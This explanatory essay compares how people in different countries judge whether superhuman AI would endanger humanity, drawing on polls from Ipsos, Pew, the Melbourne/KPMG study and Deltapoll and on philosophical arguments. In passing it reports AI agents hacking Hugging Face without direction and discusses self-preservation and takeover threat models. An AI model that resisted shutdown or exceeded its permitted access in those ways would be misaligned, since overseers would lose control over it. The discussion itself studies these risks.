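# Cross-cultural variation in intuitions about whether AI is dangerous

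## The two intuitions and what it would mean to share them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will destroy humanity or permanently take away its power to decide its own future. The people who know AI best disagree about how seriously to take this risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply concerned about AI's risks, but Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

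Some of this disagreement is about arguments, but some seems to come from what each person finds obvious before hearing any argument. The danger intuition is the immediate judgement that AI agents much smarter than humans would be dangerous to humanity. An agent is a system that pursues goals by taking its own actions, rather than only answering questions. The dismissal intuition is the immediate judgement that AI destroying or overpowering humanity is too absurd to take seriously. People on each side often speak as if their intuition were common sense. If either were, people in Tokyo and Beijing should share it as readily as people in California, so comparisons between countries bear on the dispute.

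### A statement of each

The best-known image for the danger intuition is the "gorilla problem", from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Humans became more intelligent than the other apes, which now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", as the NZ Herald quotes him. Russell argues that humans should not want to be in the same position with superintelligent machines. He was still using the comparison in December 2025, in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). In a clip from the AI Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, he makes the same judgement without the comparison or any appeal to how neural networks work. He says it "doesn't take a genius" to see that making something smarter than yourself might cause you a problem, and that Alan Turing was already lecturing on the subject in 1951.

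Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares told Yascha Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that literally everybody dies. They, too, think the central point is easy to see. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the "easy call" is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes one of their examples of a predictable fact, which is that someone who buys a lottery ticket can count on losing even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. The danger intuition is weaker than the book's thesis, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at only one in ten, and finds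 that obviously too high, still fully shares the intuition.

LeCun has stated the dismissal intuition most plainly. In 2023 he called the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control "just preposterously ridiculous". Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports the remark, and Taylor (2023) put it in the headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. His view had not softened three years later. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone directing them to, LeCun blamed leaky and badly designed test environments and told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who otherwise shares little of LeCun's tone in this debate, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026).

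The programmer Maciej Cegłowski countered the gorilla comparison in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), by imagining Stephen Hawking trying to talk a cat into its carrier. If the cat refuses, Hawking's overwhelming advantage in intelligence is no help. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) objects more directly that the gorilla gives listeners a picture of helplessness. An argument would have to name the capacities a machine would have and explain how they would give it power over people who resist. This objection is fair, but it also applies to the cat, since Hawking's failure with one cat is little evidence of what a far more capable agent could do to a whole species. Both comparisons mostly make vivid what the people using them already find plausible.

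### The Moorean shift

Suppose a friend shows you ten lines of algebra ending in "1 = 2". Even if you can't find the mistake, you will conclude that one of the lines is wrong rather than start to doubt arithmetic. Philosophers call this the Moorean shift: rejecting a premise of a valid argument because the conclusion is too implausible to accept.

The name comes from the British philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore's opponents were sceptics who held, as Ranalli explains in *G. E. Moore's Proof of an External World* (2021), that nobody can know anything about the world outside the mind, not even that they have hands. A typical sceptical argument is that you cannot know you are not dreaming, and so cannot know you have hands. In his 1939 lecture *Proof of an External World* (reprinted in 1962), Moore replied by holding up both hands, saying "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluding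 that external things exist. He admitted that he could not prove the premise about his hands, but insisted that he knew it.

Moore's companion essay, "Four Forms of Scepticism", sets out the comparison behind the shift. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had denied that anyone can know for certain that, say, this is a pencil. Moore counted four assumptions behind that denial and agreed with three. But he was more certain of knowing that this was a pencil than of any of the four, so he disputed the remaining one, that knowledge based on analogy or induction can never be certain. He ends the passage by asking "how on earth is it to be decided" which of two such certainties it is more rational to hold, and leaves the question open. Philosophers still react to the proof in very different ways, as Doulas notes in *Moore's Fourth Condition* (2026).

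The same move is available to both sides of the AI dispute. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Put in slightly weaker terms, so that it claims a serious chance and not a certainty, the argument runs as follows for someone with the danger intuition:

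1. People will build AI agents much smarter than humans.
2. Such agents, once they exist, could well destroy or overpower humanity.
3. So AI could well destroy or overpower humanity.

Someone with the dismissal intuition finds line 3 absurd. Keeping the first line and starting from the denial of the last, this person reasons backwards:

1. People will build AI agents much smarter than humans.
2. There is no serious chance that AI will destroy or overpower humanity.
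3. So such agents, once they exist, would pose no serious threat of that kind.

Both arguments are valid, and the conclusion of each contradicts something the other side holds fixed. Each side can therefore perform a Moorean shift on the other's argument without making a logical mistake. A dismisser rejects the claim that smarter agents could well overpower us, because it leads to the conclusion that there is a serious chance of disaster. A person with the danger intuition finds it incredible that we would be safe beside agents much smarter than ourselves, and so rejects the claim that there is no serious chance of disaster.

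Cegłowski came close to making this shift in public. The Idle Words talk lists six premises behind the case for AI risk, including that minds arise from ordinary physics, that many kinds of mind are possible and that an AI would want to improve itself, and it grants that disaster follows from them. Cegłowski disputes some of the premises, but he also asks the audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. A sensible person sends them away because everything about them suggests a cult. This argument resembles Moore's, but it relies on an idea's associations as well as on how incredible the idea is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that weirdness is some evidence against a claim but cannot replace examining the arguments. The response gives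 the example of the Wright brothers. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wrights on that basis lost.

Sometimes people can calculate a risk and don't need to compare certainties. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski observes that they could do this because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of how agents much smarter than humans would behave, so people have to rely far more on intuition.

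### What each side gains if everyone agrees

Moore's hands were in plain view of the audience. Speaking of the moment just past when he had held them up, Moore could tell the room "you all know it too". Nobody has yet watched a whole society live alongside agents much smarter than humans, so neither AI intuition has that kind of support. Wide agreement is the obvious substitute. If people everywhere, with different educations and different films in their heads, made the same judgement, it would have a claim to be a common-sense datum, a proposition that people treat as so secure and so widely shared that theories must fit it. (Whether common sense has to reach across all cultures to play that role is a further question.)

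The burden of proof depends on whether either intuition is such a datum. If the dismissal intuition were, its holders would not have to say which premise of the risk argument fails, just as you don't have to find the bad line in the algebra. If the danger intuition were, anyone who planned to build smarter-than-human agents would have to explain why the rest of us should expect to survive. Cappelen and colleagues try to shift the burden in that second direction in another way, by asking sceptics for a "survival story". They distinguish four: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the AIs' goals keep them from destroying us, or humans reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in these stories. Someone who regards extinction by AI as absurd on its face will feel no need to choose among them.

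An intuition is easier to explain away if only one group holds it, and each camp has tried to show that this is true of the other's. LeCun traces the fear of AI to effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many adherents in AI safety, and told Forlini that there was "paranoia" among its followers in AI laboratories. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Stuart Russell quotes that line in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* and makes a similar charge against the other camp. When a report by the research project AI100 declared superhuman robots probably impossible, he suspected "tribalism", an instinct among AI researchers to defend their field together against a perceived attack. Cegłowski calls the idea that an AI would set about improving itself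 "the most unabashedly American premise". None of these explanations shows that the belief is false, but they suggest why it would help either camp if its intuition were found in every country, since no single movement, profession or nation could then account for it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

To find out who shares an intuition, one has to ask about it, and a pollster interested in AI can ask at least four different things:

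- How do AI products make you feel?
- Do AI's benefits outweigh its harms?
- Do you worry about humans losing control of AI?
- Would AI agents much smarter than humans be dangerous if somebody built them?

Only the question about agents much smarter than humans directly measures the danger intuition. The questions about products and about benefits mostly measure general sentiment, meaning how people feel about AI products and AI in daily life. Most international polls also measure this sentiment.

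A person can consistently tell a pollster that they are excited about AI and that smarter-than-human agents would be dangerous, because both answers rest on the same belief about how powerful AI could become. Stuart Russell told the NZ Herald that AI could lead to "a golden age of humanity" in which machines free people from drudgery, but he has also written that success in AI research as currently practised "could well be catastrophic for the human race". He points out that if AI promised no benefits, nobody would work on it and the danger would never arise. When Mark Zuckerberg answered a warning about AI by saying that AI's critics were arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis, Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

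The opposite mismatch also occurs. Marcus believes AI is already doing harm and that the leading companies are accumulating dangerous amounts of power, but regards talk of human extinction as fantasy. A poll about benefits and harms would put Marcus among the pessimists but would not record this scorn for extinction scenarios.

Worry about loss of control is closer to the danger intuition but distinct from it. Humans lose control when they can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. A person may worry about this because of agents that exist today, without considering superhuman intelligence. Another may agree that superhuman agents would be dangerous but not worry, because they trust governments to forbid such agents or do not worry about distant things. A person can also expect humans to lose control without expecting extinction. Cappelen and colleagues exclude from their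 definition of existential risk one form of lost control, in which AI systems hold political power over humanity but still allow people a good deal of autonomy in their private lives.

### Dangerous if built, and whether anyone will build it

The danger intuition is a conditional judgement: it concerns what such agents would be like if they existed. Whether people will build them is a forecast. Leaving aside disasters that weaker AI might cause, the two combine by multiplication:

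P(disaster) = P(someone builds such agents) × P(disaster, if someone builds them)

Suppose one person thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will build agents much smarter than humans, and an 80 per cent chance of disaster if they do. Another thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that someone will build them, and a 5 per cent chance of disaster if they do. Both put the overall risk at 4 per cent. If researchers asked them only how likely AI is to destroy humanity, they would give the same answer, even though they disagree about both how likely such agents are to be built and how dangerous they would be.

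Real commentators divide in much the same way. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he will worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody shows that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. He rejects the forecast but seems to accept the danger, since a cloned Tyrannosaurus would need a paddock. LeCun took the opposite position in 2023, saying that AI would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence, though perhaps not for decades, and that humans would remain in control of it. More recently he has also focused on the forecast, telling Axios in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that current methods will not reach human-level AI "for quite a while". Marcus grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but asks how it would then come to kill every human.

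Soares told Mounk that AI was "still pretty dumb in a lot of ways" and that large language models alone would probably hit a plateau. Neither remark weakens the book's thesis, because the thesis is conditional. Evidence about the pace of AI progress can greatly change the forecast without changing the conditional judgement. Challenging that judgement requires an argument about the agents themselves. LeCun has made one, saying that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Russell answers that a machine pursuing almost any objective has a reason to stay switched on, because it would otherwise fail at the objective. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, regards the book's case as still open.

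The distinction also means that one person can have both intuitions. They can judge that agents much smarter than humans would be dangerous, yet find the idea of AI destroying humanity absurd because they feel sure that nobody will ever build such agents. If they tell a pollster that AI poses no threat to humanity, that isn't evidence that they lack the danger intuition. To learn whether they have it, the pollster would have to ask them to suppose that the agents already exist.

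## Surveys of how people feel about AI in general

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries how they feel about AI, and have done so for several years, so these surveys are the natural place to start comparing countries. General sentiment is only loosely related to intuitions about whether AI is dangerous, but the polls show how much feelings differ across countries and how much of that difference might come from the way people answer surveys.

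### Excitement and nervousness in 32 countries

One of the largest of these polls is the annual AI Monitor from the polling company Ipsos. Between 20 March and 3 April 2026, Ipsos asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed with a series of statements for its *AI Monitor 2026* (2026). One statement was "products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited", and another was that these products and services make the respondent nervous. The two were asked separately, so a person could agree with both, one or neither. The shares who agreed with each statement in seven of the countries were as follows.

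| Country | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% |
| India | 79% | 63% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% |
| Japan | 47% | 31% |
| Germany | 37% | 41% |
| United States | 33% | 64% |
| Canada | 26% | 67% |

These figures only partly fit the common picture of an Asia that welcomes AI and a West that fears it. The top and bottom rows fit, and so does another result: 85 per cent of respondents in China agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 34 per cent in Canada. The rows in between fit less well. Indians are as nervous as Americans, and Thais nearly so, while Germans are about as calm as the Chinese. The Japanese are the least nervous of the seven, but also less excited than the average Latin American respondent.

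Some of the nervous countries are more alike in language than in location. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as more nervous and less excited than other countries. New Zealand also fits this group, with 65 per cent of its respondents nervous. But a shared language cannot explain the results for India and Thailand, and the grouping does not explain why English speakers would feel this way.

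The regional averages vary more in excitement than in nervousness. In the Asia-Pacific region, 64 per cent of people are excited and 52 per cent are nervous. The figures are 56 and 47 per cent in Latin America, 39 and 50 in Europe, and 29 and 65 in North America. Outside North America, the regions are within five points of each other on nervousness but differ by up to 25 on excitement. These averages combine countries as different as India and Japan. Still, much of what people describe as regional differences in fear of AI is a difference in how much people hope for from it. Hope is less relevant than fear to the dispute between the danger and dismissal intuitions.

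### One question or two

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports much gloomier results from surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. The results come from a single question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life made respondents more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

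| Country | More excited | More concerned | Equally | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% |
| Italy | 12% | 50% | 37% | 2% |
| India | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| Japan | 16% | 28% | 55% | 1% |
| South Korea | 22% | 16% | 61% | 1% |

People who were mainly excited about AI were not the largest group in any of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, and they outnumbered the mainly concerned only in Israel and South Korea. In the median country, 16 per cent were mainly excited, 34 per cent mainly concerned and 42 per cent equally both. Pew did not survey people in China, so its results cannot be used to check the Ipsos figure for China, the most striking in the Ipsos table. China appears in Pew's report only because Pew asked respondents elsewhere whether they trusted it to regulate AI.

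The form of a survey question can affect how divided a country appears. In two imaginary countries, half the people are excited about AI and half are nervous. In the first, the same half feels both emotions equally strongly, and the other half feels little of either. In the second, one half is only excited and the other only nervous. Asking about each feeling separately would find 50 per cent excited and 50 per cent nervous in both countries. Asking which feeling is stronger would put nearly everybody in the first country in the "equally" group and split the second into two opposed groups. Separate questions show how common each feeling is, while the comparison shows which is stronger in people who have both.

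The Ipsos percentages also reveal how many people must have both feelings. If E per cent of a country is excited and N per cent is nervous, the share B who are both must satisfy

E + N − 100 ≤ B ≤ the smaller of E and N.

In India the shares of respondents who said they were excited and who said they were nervous add up to 142 per cent, so at least 42 per cent said they were both. The minimum overlap is 38 per cent in Thailand and 23 per cent in China. In Japan and Germany the shares add up to 78 per cent, so at least 22 per cent of respondents in each country agreed with neither statement. The American total is 97 per cent, so the share who felt both could be anywhere from zero to a third. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) confirms that many people are both excited and nervous.

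Many people who are both excited and concerned about AI choose the middle answer to Pew's question, that they feel both equally. In a survey from late 2024 and early 2025, described below, 75 per cent of South Koreans were at least moderately excited about AI. Within a few months, Pew found that only 22 per cent were more excited than concerned, while 61 per cent chose the middle answer. These results are consistent if most excited Koreans are also concerned. Ipsos found the same pattern in the United States when it asked whether AI's present impact on society was positive, negative or mixed. A majority chose "mixed", 35 per cent chose "negative" and 10 per cent chose "positive".

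Pew's middle group is hard to interpret for a different reason. It includes people torn between strong hopes and strong fears, who might well have the intuition that AI is dangerous. It also includes people with no strong feelings, who may never have thought about the matter and find "equally" the easiest answer.

### Japan in three surveys

The Korean figure comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They randomly assigned each respondent one of four subjects: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote people, or AI in general. Respondents then rated on a five-point scale how optimistic, excited and worried that subject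 made them. The researchers counted respondents as worried if they answered at least "moderately".

Gillespie and colleagues found results close to those of Ipsos for China, with over 80 per cent excited and 43 per cent worried, but very different results for Japan. Seventy per cent of their Japanese respondents were worried and only 37 per cent excited, whereas Ipsos found 31 per cent nervous and 47 per cent excited. Subtracting the percentage of negative answers from the percentage of positive ones gives Japan a score of +16 in the Ipsos survey, −12 in Pew's and −33 in that of Gillespie and colleagues.

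A habit of picking the middle of the five-point scale can't explain why so many more Japanese respondents were worried than excited, because the middle answer, "moderately", counts towards both. Timing doesn't explain much of the gap either. Ipsos asked more than a year later, but nothing in the other surveys suggests that worry about AI has fallen sharply since early 2025. The subject of the question may matter more. Ipsos asks about products and services, which may bring to mind a phone or a translation app, while a quarter of the Melbourne respondents were thinking about software that helps decide who gets a job. The words for "nervous" and "worried" may also differ in strength in Japanese in a way they don't in English. Gillespie and colleagues had one set of translators put the questionnaire into each language and another set translate it back, which catches plain errors but not every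 difference in tone.

Two of the three surveys give little support to Japan's reputation as a country at ease with AI. Gillespie and colleagues also found that the Japanese and the Finns were the least willing of all 47 nations to trust AI systems. China's optimism is better supported, since it appeared in two surveys with quite different questions, though both were online.

The Melbourne study supports the impression that countries differ more in how hopeful people are about AI than in how much they fear it. Its questions covered 13 possible harms, including hacking, misinformation, job loss and the loss of human contact. On average across these harms, the share of people who were at least moderately concerned ranged from 67 per cent in China to 87 per cent in Greece, and was almost the same in advanced economies (79 per cent) as in emerging ones (78 per cent). The share who said the benefits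 of AI outweigh the risks varied much more, from 74 per cent in Nigeria and 69 per cent in China to 32 per cent in Canada and 30 per cent in Australia. However, the list of harms did not include human extinction or losing control of AI, and someone who worries about being hacked may still find both ideas absurd.

### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of answering survey questions in a certain way, whatever they are about. Some people readily agree with any statement, and others avoid the ends of a scale. If these habits are more common in some countries than in others, they produce different survey results even where people feel the same way.

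More than six in ten Indians in the Ipsos survey agreed that AI products make them nervous, but nearly eight in ten agreed that the same products make them excited. Many Indians may have strong and mixed feelings about AI. Another obvious possibility is yes-saying, where some respondents would agree with almost any statement about AI.

Subtraction offers a partial remedy. Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's people are really excited and 40 per cent really nervous, and that yes-saying adds 15 points to both answers. The survey will report 75 and 55 per cent. Both figures are wrong, but the difference between them is still 20 points, because the same error appears on both sides and cancels out. Subtracting nervous from excited in the Ipsos table gives these scores:

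- China: +43
- India, Thailand and Japan: +16 each
- Germany: −4
- United States: −31
- Canada: −41

In the raw figures, twice as many Indians as Japanese were nervous, but the two countries score the same on this measure. The Asian countries in the table now all score positive and the Western ones all negative, a divide that yes-saying may have hidden in the raw figures. But Latin America's averages also give a positive score, +9, and Pew's results are slightly negative for India and clearly negative for Japan, so the divide is not simply between Asia and everybody else.

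The example assumed that yes-saying adds the same number of points to every answer. It is more realistic to suppose that it works only on people who would otherwise not have agreed, since everyone else is saying yes already. Let s be the share of those people who agree anyway. A true figure of E then becomes

E′ = E + s(100 − E),

and likewise for N, so that the reported difference is

E′ − N′ = (1 − s)(E − N).

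This kind of yes-saying shrinks the gap but never reverses it. If s were 0.3 in India, the reported 79 and 63 per cent would come from true figures of about 70 and 47, a difference of 23 points instead of 16, and India would be much less nervous than the United States. The value of s can't be calculated from the published figures, so the close match between Indian and American nervousness should carry only limited weight.

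Subtracting nervousness from excitement also has drawbacks. The resulting score is a poor measure of how widespread fear is, because it also rises when people become more excited. Subtraction also makes some errors worse. A wish to sound positive about technology, or a reluctance to voice doubts about an industry the government favours, raises reported excitement and lowers reported nervousness. If it adds ten points to excitement and takes ten from nervousness, the difference is off by twenty.

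Subtraction also doesn't remove the effects of comparing oneself with the people nearby. A man judging his own height will probably compare himself with the people around him, so he may call himself short in Amsterdam and tall in Manila. Steven Heine and colleagues described the same problem in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002). Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, meaning that they think of themselves more as members of groups. But when people in each region rated themselves on questionnaires, their answers didn't show the expected difference. The expected differences grew when the researchers changed the group with which respondents compared themselves.

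In surveys about AI, a mildly doubtful person in Shanghai, surrounded by enthusiasts, may therefore report being nervous, while someone with the same doubts in Toronto feels comparatively relaxed. Such comparisons pull national averages towards each other, so the real gap between China and Canada could be larger than the reported one. The strength of this effect is uncertain. People can notice their own nerves without looking at their neighbours, so they rely less on comparison when judging whether they are "nervous" than when judging whether they are "tall" or "collectivist".

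Statisticians treat all these problems as failures of measurement invariance. A question is invariant across countries if people with the same underlying feeling give the same answers wherever they live. A simple model of an answer is

reported answer = a + b × real feeling,

where a is the starting point of the scale and b is how strongly a change in feeling moves the answer. Think of two cities with different thermometers. If one thermometer always reads three degrees too high, its a is wrong, and a comparison of the two cities' average temperatures will be wrong too. If one shows Fahrenheit and the other Celsius, b differs as well, and even "ten degrees warmer than yesterday" means different things. To compare countries' averages, a researcher needs both a and b to be the same in each country. Subtracting one answer from another removes a only if it is the same for both statements, and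 it does nothing about b.

Researchers usually test for invariance by asking several questions about the same feeling. If Japanese respondents answer four questions about worry much as Germans do but answer a fifth very differently, that question probably works differently in Japan. Ipsos measures nervousness with one statement, so its published figures don't allow this test. The three surveys' disagreement about Japan is a rough substitute, and it suggests that at least one of them measures something different from the others there.

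### Who answers online surveys

Online surveys miss people who don't use the internet. Ipsos warns that its samples in China, India, Indonesia, Thailand and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed people online, and half of their respondents had a university education.

In India, two surveys taken only weeks apart evidently reached very different groups of people. Gillespie and colleagues report that 92 per cent of their Indian respondents intentionally use AI at least every few months, the highest share among the 47 countries, tied with Nigeria. Pew interviewed Indians in person weeks later and found that 35 per cent had heard nothing about AI and only 14 per cent had heard a lot. When Pew asked how AI made them feel, a quarter gave no answer, which is reasonable for people who have never heard of it.

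Samples with many educated city-dwellers who spend much of their time online probably tend to make a country look keener on AI than it is. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39 per cent of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 52 per cent of people who go online several times a day or less were mainly concerned, compared with 20 per cent of those who are online almost constantly.

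Indonesia may be a case of this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data about AI, Indonesia and China were the most excited countries in the 2025 Ipsos poll, and fewer than half of their respondents were nervous. Pew surveyed Indonesia face to face at around the same time and found that 14 per cent were mainly excited and 32 per cent mainly concerned. It also found that 43 per cent had heard nothing about AI. The form of the question explains part of the contrast, since people who feel both may decide that their concern is stronger, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

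None of the face-to-face surveys discussed here provides a check on the Chinese figures. If respondents answered honestly, unrepresentative sampling could have considerably exaggerated the gap in excitement between China and the United States, but it is unlikely to have created it. Of the people Ipsos reached in China, 83 per cent were excited. If only half of Chinese adults resemble them, and 40 per cent of the other half were excited, the national figure would be about 62 per cent. If nobody in the other half were excited, it would be about 42 per cent, still above the American 33 per cent.

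Stanford HAI reports that the country differences in the Melbourne study remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. This makes it less likely that China's figures are high merely because more graduates answered. But a farmer who never goes online may still differ from an online respondent of the same age and education, and the adjustment wouldn't correct for that.

### Changes since 2022

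Across all the countries in the Ipsos poll, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. It has changed little since, at 50 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025.

Ipsos did not survey the same countries every year, which alone can shift the averages. For 2025, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* gives averages of 52 per cent excited and 53 per cent nervous, while Stanford HAI gives 53 and 52. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied Chinese data for that year which may not appear in Ipsos' own reports. Adding one country as excited as China to a 30-country sample would raise average excitement by about one point, which may explain the discrepancy. The 13-point jump in nervousness is far too large for one added country to produce.

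Two other surveys confirm the jump. Gillespie and colleagues asked the same questions in the same 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again two years later. The average share of people who were worried rose from 49 to 62 per cent, with increases in 15 of the 17 countries. In Brazil it rose from 49 to 75 per cent. In the United States, where Pew has used the same question since 2021, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. Three surveys with different questions and countries found increases of 13 or 14 points over periods that include ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT is the most likely cause, though none of the surveys was designed to isolate its effect.

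The evidence is more mixed on whether people have become more sceptical of AI's benefits. In the Ipsos poll, the average share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 per cent in 2022 to 59 per cent in 2025, with rises of 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. In the Melbourne study, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50 to 41 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and from 72 to 55 per cent in India. A "drawback" may be something people have already met in a product they use, while a "risk" is something that might yet happen, so the same person could say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks but not its risks. The Ipsos trend has also begun to turn. In 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks.

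Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Indian culture can't have changed that much in a year, so either events changed people's feelings or the poll reached different people. Such fast changes count against treating a country's current level of nervousness as an expression of its ancient culture. The order of the countries has been steadier than the levels. In each recent year of the Ipsos poll, North Americans and Europeans have generally been less excited and more nervous than others. Lasting differences between countries, whether in culture, economic prospects or trust in government, could explain that order.

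Differences within one country can also be as large as those between countries, and can shrink quickly. In 2021, 31 per cent of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 43 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that by June 2026 these figures had risen to 55 and 59 per cent. The share of young adults who were mainly excited fell from 25 to 11 per cent over the same period. Among all American adults in 2026, 52 per cent were mainly concerned and 9 per cent were mainly excited.

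At least some of this concern is about jobs rather than machines overpowering people. In the same survey, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Pew's measure of concern does not distinguish a young American who fears being replaced at work from a computer scientist who fears human extinction.

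## Surveys that ask about losing control and extinction

In October 2023, shortly before the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety, a UK government body commissioned a survey that asked people in nine countries about human extinction. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed between 1,090 and 1,164 adults online in each of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The results appear in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. Few surveys since then have measured the intuition that AI is dangerous more directly in so many countries.

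### Extinction as a global priority

Respondents said whether they agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a statement about AI published that May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. Agreement ranged from 40 per cent in Germany to 56 per cent in South Korea, and no more than 13 per cent disagreed in any country.

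Optimism about AI did not always go with less interest in preventing extinction. South Korea was one of only three countries, with Italy and Singapore, where the largest group of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks. In Germany the largest group thought it had more risks, yet Germans were the least likely to agree with the statement about preventing extinction.

People weighing AI's benefits against its risks have to consider everything it might do, and usually give most weight to the likeliest outcomes, but to decide whether preventing extinction deserves priority they only have to consider one outcome, which may be unlikely. A woman in Seoul who expects AI to cure diseases and make people richer, but sees a one-in-twenty chance that it will kill everybody, can consistently say that AI has more benefits than risks and that preventing extinction should be a global priority.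 Someone who, like Marcus, is pessimistic about AI but scornful of extinction scenarios has reason to give the opposite answers. A country's optimism about AI is evidently a poor guide to its concern about extinction. Pessimists within each country may still have been the most likely to support the priority, since national totals don't show which people agreed.

People can also agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority without finding the danger obvious. The statement assumes some risk of extinction and mentions no trade-offs in reducing it. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could easily agree, just as people who don't expect a fire buy fire insurance. Disagreement is more informative, because anyone who finds the idea absurd would have good reason to disagree. So few people disagreed that firm dismissal seems to have been a minority view in all nine countries.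 It may have been more common than 13 per cent, though, because at least 47 per cent of Germans neither agreed nor disagreed, and some of them may have thought the question too silly to deserve an opinion.

The order of the countries deserves less weight than the general level of agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence in July 2023, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. No country in the Deltapoll survey exceeded 56 per cent, so its American result and that of the July voter poll, taken three months apart, must have differed by at least 14 points. South Korea and Germany differed by only 16. The two American polls may have reached different kinds of people or offered different answer options. If such details can change one country's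 result by 14 points, a similar gap between two countries may be weak evidence about their cultures.

Deltapoll also found that in nearly all nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about humans losing control of AI. Similar majorities worried about criminals using AI for cyberattacks and about AI helping people design biological weapons. Some respondents may worry specifically about losing control of AI, but others probably worry about any serious danger a pollster mentions.

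### Help or harm in the World Risk Poll

The 2019 World Risk Poll included China, which Deltapoll's survey did not, and was far larger. The polling company Gallup, which runs the poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, asked 154,195 people in 142 countries whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The shares who expected mostly harm, listed below, come from a 2020 analysis by an Oxford University commission, reported in The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*.

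| Region | Mostly harm |
|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 49% |
| North America | 47% |
| Europe | 43% |
| Southeast Asia | 25% |
| East Asia | 11% |

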